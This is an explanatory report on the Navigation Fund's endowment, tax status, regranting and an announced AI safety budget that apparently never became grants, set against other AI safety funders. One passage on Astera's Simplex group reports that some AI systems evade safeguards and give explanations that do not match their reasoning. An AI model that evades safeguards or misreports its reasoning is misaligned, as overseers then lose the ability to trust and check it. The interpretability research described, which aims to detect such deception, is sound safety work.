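# The Navigation Fund among AI safety funders: its size, its role and its shared grantees

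## The Navigation Fund, its money and its causes

The Navigation Fund is a grantmaking charity in Berkeley, California, with about $1.3 billion in assets. Most of its known grants go to farm animal welfare, criminal justice and climate change. When it opened to the public in November 2023, it also named "safe AI" as a cause, with a reported plan to spend $20 million a year on it. AI safety here means research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. A few donors pay for most of it. One of them, the FTX Future Fund, had shut down a year earlier when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it failed, so a new fund of this size could have made a real difference to the field.

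The money comes from Jed McCaleb, an American programmer who started the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and co-founded the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar. McCaleb left Ripple in 2013 with 9 billion units of its currency, XRP, and later sold nearly all of them, according to Invezz's *Jed McCaleb-backed nonprofit invests $500M in Nvidia AI chips* (2023). In March 2026, Forbes put McCaleb's remaining crypto fortune at about $3.9 billion, in an article available on QOSHE as *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026).

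McCaleb also finances the Astera Institute, a separate science organisation that he founded in 2020 with his spouse, the biologist Seemay Chou. The $1 billion he has committed to brain-inspired AI and the $600 million he has pledged to neuroscience go through Astera and are not part of the Navigation Fund's budget. In their letter to the Giving Pledge (a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth), Chou and McCaleb (2025) promised to give away the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes. They mentioned neither organisation, so the letter doesn't indicate how much more the fund might receive.

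### Endowment and legal form

The fund began in 2022 as the Further Future Foundation and now files with the US tax authority as Navigation Charitable Fund. *The Navigation Fund*, its entry in Cause IQ's database of American nonprofits, lists a Form 990-N for 2022. Charities that normally take in $50,000 or less can file this short electronic notice, so the organisation was then little more than a shell. It received its tax exemption in March 2023, according to Holdings' *Navigation Charitable Fund*.

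The Silicon Valley Community Foundation provided the fund's endowment of $1.309 billion the same year. That foundation is itself a public charity. Wealthy donors give it money or assets, take the tax deduction, and later advise it where to send the proceeds. The records therefore list the community foundation as the giver, while press coverage and the fund's own supporters connect the money with McCaleb.

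Sources conflict on whether the fund is a private foundation or a public charity. *The Navigation Fund*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, calls it a private foundation. Grantable, a service for grant seekers, labels its return a Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations. But Grantable leaves blank the qualifying distributions and the distributable amount, which only a private foundation would have to report, and Grantable's *Open Science Grants* lists the same year's return as an ordinary Form 990. Cause IQ also has a Form 990 for 2023, and Holdings classes the fund as a public charity.

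The tax forms show that The Navigation Fund is legally a public charity, although it looks like a private foundation in the everyday sense of a rich person's giving vehicle. Form 990 is for exempt organisations "except private foundations", as stated in the printed heading of Windward Fund's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Private foundations file a different form, such as Fund for Nonviolence's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*. They cannot file the 990-N either, however small they are.

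It probably has that status because of two rules. A new charity that can reasonably expect broad support counts as public for its first five years, regardless of the support it actually receives, and money from another public charity, such as a community foundation, generally counts in full as public support.

American law requires private foundations, but not public charities, to pay out roughly 5 per cent of their investment assets each year. If the fund's whole $1.3 billion endowment counted, the minimum would be about $65 million a year. A private foundation and its insiders also ordinarily may not own more than a fifth of any business between them, a limit that would have been awkward for this fund for reasons explained below.

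Private foundations also have to disclose more than public charities. A private foundation must publish the names of its larger donors and every grantee, including individuals. A public charity can leave donors' names out of the public copy of its tax return. It lists the organisations it gave more than $5,000 and reports grants to individuals only as totals.

### Assets and yearly grants

The databases have two full years of accounts. The figures below are from Grantable, except the 2023 grant total, which is the sum of the two payments Cause IQ records.

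| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,313.2 million | $19.0 million |
| Expenses | $5.1 million | $39.3 million |
| Grants | $4.1 million (2 grants) | $35.1 million (9 grants) |
| Assets at year's end | $1,308.1 million | $1,289.5 million |

Holdings gives a revenue of $441.4 million, which doesn't match the revenue for either year. It may be gross receipts, which include the full proceeds of any securities sold.

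The 2024 grants come to about 2.7 per cent of assets, a little over half of what a private foundation of the same size would have to distribute. By early 2026, the fund reported on its home page, *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems*, that it was granting over $60 million a year, which is close to 5 per cent of the 2024 assets. It is unclear whether all of that is its own money, since it also offers to regrant and pool funds for other donors. Grantable's records, last updated in April 2026, did not include a tax return for 2025.

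A percentage of total assets may also misrepresent how much the fund could spend, because much of the endowment seems to have gone into a single company. In October 2023, shortly before the public launch, the cloud computing firm Voltage Park announced that it had bought 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the processors then most in demand for training AI models, for about $500 million. Reuters' *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips* described the firm as a nonprofit backed by McCaleb's money. w.media's *Nonprofit purchases $500 million of AI data center chips* (2023) called it a wholly owned subsidiary of the Navigation Fund. The firm planned to rent out computing power cheaply while chips were scarce.

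ChainCatcher's *Lightning AI merges with Voltage Park, supported by Ripple co-founders* (2026), which relays a Forbes report, says the fund had put $900 million into Voltage Park and calls this a grant. It was probably an investment, because the fund's expenses for 2023 and 2024 together were only about $44 million, so it cannot have booked a $900 million grant in those years. The fund's income also suggests an investment. In 2024 it earned $19 million on its investments, which would be a poor return of about 1.5 per cent on $1.3 billion. On the roughly $400 million left after Voltage Park, the return would be about 4.6 per cent, which is what cash and bonds paid that year.

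If this reading is right, the fund's grants in 2024 were nearer 9 per cent of the money it could readily spend, a larger share than the headline ratio suggests, and the value of its endowment now depends heavily on one AI business. Voltage Park merged with the software company Lightning AI in January 2026, and Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised it, put the value of the combined company at over $2.5 billion. According to ChainCatcher, the fund keeps a significant stake. Renting out chips is not AI safety work, so none of this money should be counted in the fund's safety grants.

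### Regranting and how to read the returns

Regranting means giving money to an intermediary that passes it on to the final recipients. It suits a young organisation like the fund, which had three employees in 2023, because the intermediary can take on much of the paperwork of paying dozens of small charities. But outsiders can then no longer see where the money goes.

Cause IQ lists two recipients from the fund's 2023 return. Food System Innovations received $2.375 million for general support, and the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program received $1.75 million for criminal justice reform. Vanguard Charitable sponsors donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which donors recommend later grants. But in the programme description on the same return, the fund counted 36 grantees: five climate organisations with a total of $375,000, fourteen in criminal justice with $1.6 million, and seventeen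 in farm animal welfare with $2 million.

The two sets of numbers nearly match. The farm animal and climate money adds up to exactly $2.375 million, the sum that went to Food System Innovations, so that organisation presumably passed on both, although a reader would not expect climate grants from the words "general support". The criminal justice money is $150,000 less than the sum that went to Vanguard Charitable, perhaps because some of it was still in the account at the end of the year or because the fund rounded its totals. Only the programme description shows that these two payments funded 36 organisations, and neither it nor the list of recipients names them.

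In 2024 the sums were larger and the pattern was the same. Impala's *Navigation Charitable Fund*, another database entry, lists $17.1 million to Vanguard Charitable, $16.6 million to the Humane America Animal Foundation in Claremont, California, and $5 million to New York University. The first two totals evidently cover both 2023 and 2024. Impala's three shares add up to 99 per cent of all the money, which leaves no room for a separate entry for Food System Innovations, so Humane America is most likely the same organisation under another name. Subtracting the 2023 payments leaves about $15.4 million for Vanguard Charitable in 2024 and about $14.2 million for Humane America. These two intermediaries together received some 84 per cent of the year's grants.

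The direct grants were mostly small, with a median of $70,000. The $5 million to New York University was for what the fund described only as a new programme area. Grantable also lists $300,000 to VSV Leadership to develop a prototype, $70,000 to Fideus Labs for an open science project, and $47,000 to a public relations firm for the logistics of a project on digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems have experiences or moral status.

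The returns therefore list almost no AI safety organisations, but this is weak evidence that the fund does not support them. A safety grant paid from the Vanguard Charitable account would not appear in the fund's list of recipients. Vanguard Charitable's own return lists the grants of thousands of account holders together, so it would not show which ones came from the fund. Tracing the money to a grantee requires an announcement from the fund or the grantee.

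The fund also acts as an intermediary. On its Every.org donation page, *The Navigation Fund*, it collects gifts from the public for a Cage-Free Fund and distributes them to charities that press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

### Leadership, grantmaking and causes

David Coman-Hidy is president of the fund, with a salary of $360,904 in 2024, and Andrea Gunn is executive vice president. Seemay Chou chairs the board and, according to Astera Institute's site, is also Astera's co-founder. The other board members in the 2024 return were Jeff Gramm, Jen Pahlka and, until July of that year, Randall O'Reilly. McCaleb is not listed as an officer or director. The fund and Astera thus share people as well as a source of money, which is one reason outsiders confuse the two.

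Programme officers run the individual causes. The fund's 2024 return lists three: Erin Keith for criminal justice reform, Jesse Marks for farm animal welfare and Karthik Ram for open science. It lists none for AI or for climate, but the fund certainly made climate grants, so the lack of an AI officer is at most a hint about its work on AI.

The fund invites applicants by default because, it explains, an open call would take hundreds or thousands of hours of work by organisations it could not support. This explanation comes from its grants page, whose text is preserved in Granted AI's *Navigation Fund*. A group that thinks it fits can fill in an "Introduce Yourself" form and hope for an invitation. The farm animal programme, the best example of the fund's routine, has three grant cycles a year, Grantable reports. It makes most grants between March and September, with occasional exceptions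 for urgent proposals. The programme makes unrestricted, project and multi-year grants, and it turns down animal sanctuaries and campaigns to change individual diets.

At launch the fund had five causes: safe AI, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, open science (making research freely and quickly available) and climate change. By early 2026 its home page listed only climate, farm animals and criminal justice. Open science has moved to Astera, although the fund still expects the research it pays for to appear openly and without waiting for a journal. Its work on digital sentience has also moved to Astera, according to a note in Longview Philanthropy's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. The fund began that fellowship programme jointly with Longview, which advises large donors and runs its own funds. The fund also supports nuclear safety through a partnership with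 Longview, and lists this work on its grants page but not among its three main causes.

Safe AI does not appear on either page. The Granted AI database nevertheless lists the fund under "AI Safety and Governance" and tells applicants that the fund supports technical safety research and policy. That description is Granted AI's own, and nothing in the text it copied from the fund supports it.

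## What the fund announced and what it paid for AI safety

The $20 million a year associated with the fund's safe AI programme was an announced budget, the amount a funder intends to spend. The public record contains no grants from the programme. A funder awards a grant when it commits a sum to a specific recipient, and pays it when it transfers the money, sometimes over several years. The amounts budgeted, awarded and paid can differ widely. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, planned to invest more than $1 billion across its programmes within a year. By late September 2026 it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey by a platform for public grantmaking.

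### The source of the $20 million

When it launched in November 2023, the fund promised on its website to "explore opportunities to promote altruistic and beneficial outcomes from AI". This was more tentative than its language on the other four causes, where it described what it already supported or invested in. The AI statement also didn't mention catastrophic risk, the main concern of the largest AI safety funders.

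The fund advertised six jobs at the time, including four for programme officers, one each for climate, criminal justice, open science and safe AI. Vincent Weisser copied the cause descriptions and job list into an EA Forum post, *The Navigation Fund launched + is hiring a program officer* (2023). The rest of the title describes the officer's task as leading "the distribution of $20M annually for AI safety", with pay starting at $200,000. The $20 million figure does not appear in the body of the post. Weisser may have taken it from the job advertisement, which a commenter could no longer find.

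An early version of the forum's wiki entry on the fund said the $20 million was for "a number of cause areas", and an editor later removed the figure. The entry cites only Weisser's post and a Forbes profile of McCaleb, so whoever wrote the early version probably took the figure from Weisser's title and left out the restriction to AI.

The fund's later spending fits Weisser's version better. It granted $35.1 million in 2024, far more than a $20 million budget for all causes would have allowed. In early 2026 it listed three causes and reported $60 million a year, which would average $20 million for each. A $20 million budget for AI alone was therefore a realistic plan in 2023.

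### The search for a programme officer and for grants

The fund apparently never filled the safe AI post on the advertised terms. American charities must list their top executives on their tax returns, along with their five best-paid other employees who earn more than $100,000. Grantable's data for 2024 shows only four such employees at the fund, all paid less than $190,000: a grants and operations director and the programme officers for criminal justice, farm animals and open science. An AI officer on $200,000 a year would have earned more than $100,000 after just over six months. The return could still omit someone who started late in the year or worked as a contractor.

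In its November 2026 bulletin, Manifund wrote that the $20 million "seems to have not materialized" and that the fund's website no longer mentions it. Manifund also left the fund out of its profiles of thirteen active funders. But Manifund relies on public information, so it would have missed grants that neither the fund nor the grantee announced.

The tax returns suggest that the fund gave little or nothing directly to AI safety organisations in 2023 and 2024. All 36 grantees in Cause IQ's data for 2023 worked on other causes, and the recipients already named received all but roughly $100,000 of the 2024 grants. Any substantial AI safety grant in either year would have had to go through an intermediary.

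Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, cannot settle the matter, because Manifund compiles it from public sources and its coverage of private donors is thin. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, Trace has individual entries for only 9 per cent of an estimated $47 million.

Grantees sometimes name funders whose own records don't show the grant, but their lists of supporters need careful reading here. Topos Institute's *Supporters* page thanks Jed McCaleb and doesn't mention The Navigation Fund. This looks like a personal gift, as were McCaleb's earlier donations through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and it doesn't belong in The Navigation Fund's total.

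### Grants for digital sentience

The fund did pay for work on digital sentience. Its largest known grant for such work was $5 million to New York University in 2024. The university's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program combined it with $1 million from Polaris Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic, to set up an endowment that May. The programme announced both gifts in *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy* (2024), and the fund's tax return shows the same $5 million as paid.

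The $6 million endowment turned a two-year-old programme into a permanent centre under the philosopher Jeff Sebo. Universities invest endowments and usually spend 4 to 5 per cent of them each year, which would give the centre $240,000 to $300,000 a year. Not all of that money would go to work on AI, since the centre studies the minds and moral status of "nonhumans, including animals and AIs", according to Daily Nous' *NYU Receives $6 Million for Mind, Ethics, & Policy Center* (2024).

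A year later the fund joined Longview and Macroscopic in the Digital Sentience Consortium. Longview hosted it, and its programme officer Zach Freitas-Groff announced it on 28 May 2025 under the username zdgroff (2025), in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*. Applicants had until 9 July to seek one of three kinds of funding:

- Research fellowships paid for one or two years of work by people with a doctorate or equivalent experience, mainly in computer science and neuroscience. Legal scholars and applied social scientists could also apply. Fellows at a university would receive a salary of $55,000 to $100,000, and those paid directly a stipend of $80,000 to $125,000, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.
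- Career transition fellowships gave a living stipend to people moving into the subject, such as students, AI researchers, civil servants and founders of nonprofits.
- Grants for applied work could pay for new organisations, new programmes at existing ones, or single projects. Topics included how to test AI systems for signs of sentience and how political institutions might treat AI systems with preferences of their own.

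In *Digital Minds in 2025* (2026), Caviola, Saad and Millership, who edit a newsletter on the subject, called this the first large-scale funding call in the field. The announcement did not give a total budget or each partner's share, so the fund's contribution is unknown.

The results are also mostly unknown. After the round closed, Longview told potential donors that it still had about $2.5 million in vetted, unfunded proposals that were ready to start. Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund* preserves a copy of that appeal. The shortfall equalled about 7 per cent of what the Navigation Fund had granted in 2024, so the fund could easily have covered it.

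Longview opened another round in 2026, with grants for applied work typically between $50,000 and $2 million. The call for proposals, which closed on 24 July, doesn't list the Navigation Fund or Astera as a partner. Longview's announcement, *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026), doesn't name any recipients from 2025.

### Whether digital sentience counts as AI safety

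Some people in the field count AI welfare as part of AI safety. Manifund lists it among Macroscopic's priorities "within AI safety", and the opportunities board on effectivealtruism.org filed the consortium's call for applied work under "AI Safety & Policy". Several of the consortium's research topics, such as whether a model's reports about its internal states are accurate, also matter for detecting deception by models. Longview also preferred applicants who understood how digital sentience interacts with existential risk from AI (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects).

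But AI safety work tries to protect people from AI systems, while work on digital sentience asks whether AI systems themselves need protection. In its 2025 call for applied work, Longview treated the two as separate fields. It praised the mentorship programmes that had brought researchers into AI safety and wanted "similar work for digital sentience". *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) likewise puts digital sentience outside catastrophic risk, and says that the new fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, expects all such topics together to make up only a small minority of its grants.

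The two aims can conflict. In its 2026 call, Longview warned that "overzealous sympathy for AI models" could block steps to reduce risk. For example, a developer who believed a model could suffer might hesitate to shut it down or retrain it.

The second view is more convincing, because most of these grants would not serve a donor who wants to prevent harm by AI. The classification also matters fairly little, given the amounts involved. The known grants, including $47,000 for the logistics of a digital sentience project, come to about $5 million plus an undisclosed share of the consortium, while three years at $20 million a year would have been $60 million.

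### Astera and Simplex

It is unclear what the Astera Institute has done with the digital sentience work it took over from the fund. The Astera Foundation, which runs the institute's finances and operations, describes its activities as neuroscience and AI, science, and strategic investments, and doesn't list a digital sentience programme. The closest work is Astera's $600 million neuroscience effort under Doris Tsao, which includes research on how the brain produces conscious experience. That research could eventually help answer whether machines are conscious, but it doesn't continue the consortium's grants.

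Astera funds AI safety mainly through the research group Simplex. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, founded Simplex to study interpretability, or what goes on inside AI models. They explain their approach in *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025), an interview on Astera's website.

Simplex starts from the fact that language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. To predict well, a model has to track which situation it is probably in. Usually several situations fit the text so far, so an ideal predictor would assign each a probability and update these after every new word. With three possible situations, the probabilities can be drawn as a point inside a triangle, and the point moves with each update. A branch of physics called computational mechanics lets researchers calculate in advance which points an ideal predictor would produce.

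Shai and Riechers trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on simple patterns and looked for those points in its internal activity. The points formed a fractal that resembles a Sierpinski triangle (a triangle made of ever smaller triangles). The theory had predicted this shape, so they knew what to look for.

The research is indirectly useful for safety. Riechers told Mahalingam that some AI systems evade safeguards or explain their answers in ways that don't match their reasoning. If researchers knew what form a model's beliefs take inside the network, they could compare those beliefs with the model's answers. Simplex is doing basic science at this stage, though, and a transformer trained on simple patterns is very different from a commercial model that might be deceiving someone.

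In an August 2025 interview, Astera described Simplex as a grantee. By early 2026, Astera's job advertisement for a research scientist described the Simplex team as leading the safety part of Obelisk, Astera's programme on thinking machines. Neither the interview nor the advertisement gives a sum for Simplex. Astera also supports Steve Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Astera typically supports its fellows for several years.

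The other two parts of Obelisk are neuroscience and AGI. Astera's AGI researchers want to build intelligent systems on principles taken from the brain, and McCaleb's $1 billion is for this work. Like the large AI companies, Astera is therefore trying to build the kind of technology that its safety researchers worry about. Simplex's work could contribute to this too, since a good theory of how networks represent the world would help people build stronger systems as well as check them. A grantmaker with no AGI project could fund safety research without this conflict of interest, and in 2023 the Navigation Fund looked like such a grantmaker.

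### What became of the safe AI programme

The fund may still make small AI safety grants privately, through Vanguard Charitable or another intermediary. A programme of $20 million a year is much less likely, at least for 2024. The two main intermediaries received about $29.6 million from the fund that year, and spending $20 million of it on AI safety would have left less than $10 million for farm animals, criminal justice and climate. The databases have no tax return that could rule out such a programme for 2025.

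The programme may instead have moved to Astera. A transfer would have been easy to arrange with Seemay Chou at both organisations, and Astera now supports the kind of research a safe AI officer might have chosen. But the transfer Longview noted covers only digital sentience. Astera was also founded three years before the fund opened and has a larger endowment of over $3 billion, so it didn't need the fund's money or mandate to support Simplex.

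The fund most likely dropped the plan before properly starting it. This would explain why it seems to have had no AI officer, why it has no known AI safety grantees and why the cause disappeared from its website. The fund may have looked for opportunities, as it had promised, and found digital sentience more attractive. It described its 2024 grant to New York University as the start of a new programme area, which suggests it didn't regard the grant as part of safe AI, a cause it had announced the year before.

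## How large it is beside the other funders

The Navigation Fund has one of the larger endowments among funders with any announced interest in AI safety. Its yearly grants to all causes are mid-sized for that group, and its known grants for AI safety are very small.

Four other funders make useful comparisons. The biggest, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. For most of its history it worked as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it changed its name partly because outsiders still equated it with Good Ventures after it had begun to work for many donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds, chiefly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The other two are Longview and the Long-Term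 Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants until it closed in August 2026.

### Assets and total giving

The Navigation Fund is funded by an endowment, unlike the other four. Coefficient recommends grants, which partners such as Good Ventures pay for. SFF, which describes itself as a "virtual fund", collects and evaluates applications, and its donors supply the money. Longview mostly advises its clients on which grants to make. The LTFF depended on donations and had about $3.7 million left when it closed.

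The Navigation Fund has $1.3 billion of its own, which is probably more than any of the other funders holds. But holdings are a poor guide to spending power, because an adviser's balance sheet doesn't include its donors' fortunes. By the time Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name, it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away over $4 billion, about three times the Navigation Fund's endowment.

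Yearly giving to all causes is a fairer comparison. The Navigation Fund granted $35.1 million in 2024 and by early 2026 reported a pace of over $60 million a year. SFF's donors gave about $35 million in 2025, and Longview directed over $75 million, so the three are of similar size. Coefficient directed far more, over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

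### Giving to AI safety

The figures for other funders in the table below come from Manifund's November 2026 bulletin. Besides the four comparators and the funders already introduced, the table includes Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the Astralis Foundation, a British organisation that pools money from more than a dozen donors.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the figures cover |
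|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | about $1 billion | Published grants from two funds in 2025; planned commitments in 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | about $60 million | $200 million | Clients' gifts made on its advice, plus its own funds |
| SFF | about $35 million | $64 million | Recommended grants, including some for other causes |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | up to $100 million | The 2026 budget also covers animal welfare |
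| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | The 2026 figure is Manifund's estimate |
| LTFF and its successor | $1.2 million | $4 million | The 2026 figure is mostly the LTFF's remaining money |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | about $100 million | A target from a job advertisement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate; includes biological and cyber defence |
| Navigation Fund, identified grants | none | none | Leaves out digital sentience |
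| *HYPOTHETICAL: Navigation Fund at its announced budget* | *$20 million* | *$20 million* | *No known grants correspond to this row* |

At $20 million, the Navigation Fund would have ranked fifth in 2025 among funders with a known figure, behind Macroscopic and ahead of Schmidt Sciences. In 2026 the same amount would only tie it with Schmidt Sciences for ninth in Manifund's full list, which includes several funders omitted above.

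The money would have mattered most in 2024, the first full year after the announcement. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to its technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding work that year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. SFF's total was $41 million, Longview's was under $30 million, and the LTFF was giving $5 million to $6 million a year. A safe AI programme operating that year would therefore have been about half the size of SFF and more than three times the size of the LTFF. In 2026 it would have been about 2 per cent of what Coefficient expected to commit.

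### Why the rows don't add up

Coefficient's $409 million total shows most of the problems. Since its name change, Coefficient has listed grants separately for each fund instead of in a shared database, so Manifund had to add up two lists, one for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund ($324.3 million in 2025) and one for the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund ($85.0 million).

According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* page, the second fund supports work that fits neither Coefficient's AI fund nor its biosecurity fund, such as research fellowships, career support and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. Much of this work brings people into AI safety, but some concerns pandemics or global catastrophes in general, so counting all $85.0 million overstates the AI share.

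The lists are also incomplete. In its CEO's letter, Coefficient Giving counted more than 200 grants for technical AI safety alone in 2025, worth $157 million, but the public list for its whole AI fund has only 189 grants for that year. Coefficient's own total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 is $351 million, and it is unclear whether this includes AI policy. A cautious minimum might be about $350 million. The difference between that and $409 million is about as much as Longview directed to AI safety in total that year.

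Late publication distorts the current year even more. By mid-October 2026 the two lists showed about $287 million in grants for the year, while Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund could not find the largest of the new grants on the lists. It was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Totals for past years also change. The Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

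Longview's row includes grants that it recommended and its clients paid for, so the same dollars can appear in both Longview's total and a client's. The total also depends on when the count was made and what it covers. In a late 2025 appeal, Longview reported over $50 million for the year across AI, nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks. A staff member later put the AI part at over $60 million, and the $75 million for all causes comes from a 2026 job advertisement. The $200 million for 2026 is a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. An earlier edition of Manifund's bulletin listed $350 million instead.

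SFF's row consists of recommendations, and some of that money may never be paid. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Some recipients work on subjects other than AI safety. The 2025 recommendations include $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and the 2026 list on the fund's home page includes over $1 million for a foundation that works on extending human life.

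Finally, some money passes through two funders. Coefficient awarded BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Most of the LTFF's remaining money went into Lightcone Commons, a new grant round with a separate entry in Manifund's list. Moskovitz is paying $29.0 million of SFF's 2026 main round, and it is unclear whether Coefficient's $1 billion includes it. Adding up the rows would therefore overstate the field's income by an unknown amount. The ranking is more reliable, because no plausible correction would bring Coefficient's total near the others.

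### How Coefficient investigates a grant

Coefficient's staff usually find grantees themselves. An investigator first talks to a promising person or organisation and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months studying the plan, the budget and what grants of different sizes would achieve. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* estimates that this takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Senior staff then review a fuller write-up and decide, usually within two weeks. After that, a partner such as Good Ventures does the legal checks and pays the grant, as happens with over 99.5 per cent of those that Coefficient's staff approve.

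Applicants who answer an open call for proposals can skip the first step. Coefficient has also shortened the process for AI work, where a typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the investigator. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from first conversation to approval.

Coefficient can do this at scale because it has a large staff. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grantmaking teams and ten in Longview's AI programme. The Navigation Fund's 2024 tax return lists three programme officers for all its causes.

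### How SFF's S-process divides the money

SFF relies on a changing group of outside evaluators, called recommenders. Twelve served in 2025. In the S-process (short for "simulation process"), each recommender states how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant and how fast that value falls as the applicant receives more. The recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their figures. The donor decides how much to defer to each recommender. A program calculates the grants from all the figures, and the donor can adjust them.

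In a simplified example of the calculation, a laboratory and a school apply, and the donor lets one recommender, Ana, direct $60,000 and another, Ben, direct $30,000. Ana values the laboratory's first dollar at 10 and the school's at 6. Ben sees no value in the laboratory and values the school's first dollar at 8. Each of these values falls by 1 for every $10,000 the applicant receives, whoever directed it.

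The program lets Ana and Ben take turns placing $1,000 wherever they value it most. Ben's $30,000 all goes to the school, which lowers Ana's value for another dollar there from 6 to 3. Ana still values another dollar to the laboratory at 4 after it has received $60,000, so all of Ana's money goes there. If Ana had acted alone, the laboratory would have received $50,000 and the school $10,000, at which point Ana would have valued another dollar to either at 5.

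The school needed only one keen supporter, and Ben's support freed Ana's money for the laboratory. Something similar happens in real rounds. In 2025 SFF recommended $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group. All but $46,000 of that came from the three recommenders in the "Freedom Track", one of three panels. A committee voting on each grant might well have rejected the institute. SFF partly offsets this effect by adding a simulated recommender that averages everyone's figures. This simulated recommender accounted for $3.58 million of the round.

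SFF's main round is slow. Applications for 2026 closed on 22 April, and SFF published the results on 30 September. Applicants who need money sooner can get Speculation Grants, which are made outside the normal timetable by about 40 people, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. An early grant counts towards whatever SFF later recommends for the same applicant in the main round, but the applicant keeps all of it even if SFF recommends less. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had received about $434,000 before SFF recommended $289,000 in the 2025 round.

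### How Longview advises donors

Longview works out a giving strategy with a wealthy client, its specialists recommend grants that fit it, and the client decides whether to fund them. This service is for people who can give at least $1 million a year. Donors of more than $100,000 can instead pay into a private fund and let Longview's grantmakers choose the grants. The main private fund for AI safety, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months.

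Longview sends its reports on these funds to donors instead of publishing them, which it says lets it back riskier or confidential projects. Outsiders can therefore check its total only roughly. Its one public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025 and made six grants. Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds for ordinary donors, reports in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that Longview is now closing the Emerging Challenges Fund.

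### How the LTFF worked and why it closed

The LTFF began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, when few others made grants in AI safety. It specialised in individuals and very young projects. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. People could apply without an introduction, and part-time managers made the decisions. Most of these managers worked mainly in research, policy or running organisations, and the fund relied on the judgement they had gained there.

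The LTFF was shrinking well before it closed. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but its database shows only 20 for 2025. One of the outgoing managers explained the closure in *Closing the LTFF* (2026). Other grantmakers had set up large programmes of their own, and the managers had found work they thought more useful. Some of the grants the writer was most excited about, such as those to individuals and companies or for work close to politics, had also caused legal trouble out of proportion to their size. The managers gave up the name because they thought a new team should earn its own reputation.

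Of the remaining $3.7 million, about $2.8 million was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, which uses a version of the S-process. The other $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. It typically gives less than $150,000 and had published no grants by 1 November. Giving What We Can decided that it could not rely on its earlier evaluation of the LTFF to assess the new fund, because the team and scope are different.

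### The Navigation Fund's approach

The Navigation Fund describes its grantmaking as "led by practitioners with clear, experience-driven views on how change happens". It looks for risky projects in areas that other funders overlook. Like the LTFF, it trusts people who know the work from the inside, but it employs its programme officers full-time, and they invite most applicants. In practice, its method is closer to Coefficient's, though it has far fewer people.

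The Navigation Fund depends heavily on having someone on its staff who knows a field well enough to find projects in it. SFF can recruit recommenders for a single round, and Longview can recommend a grant and let a client pay. Without an AI safety officer, the Navigation Fund had no obvious way to choose AI safety grants despite its large endowment, although it could have paid another funder to choose them.

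### What an AI safety applicant could expect

Although the LTFF has closed, people who want a modest grant to begin a project still have other options. The Transformative AI Fund takes applications at any time and aims to answer in six to eight weeks, though it warns applicants of delays. Coefficient handed its programme for career changes to BlueDot in September 2026. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety full-time, and decides in 12 days on average. It also offers grants of up to $20,000 for small projects, and decides on those in about five days.

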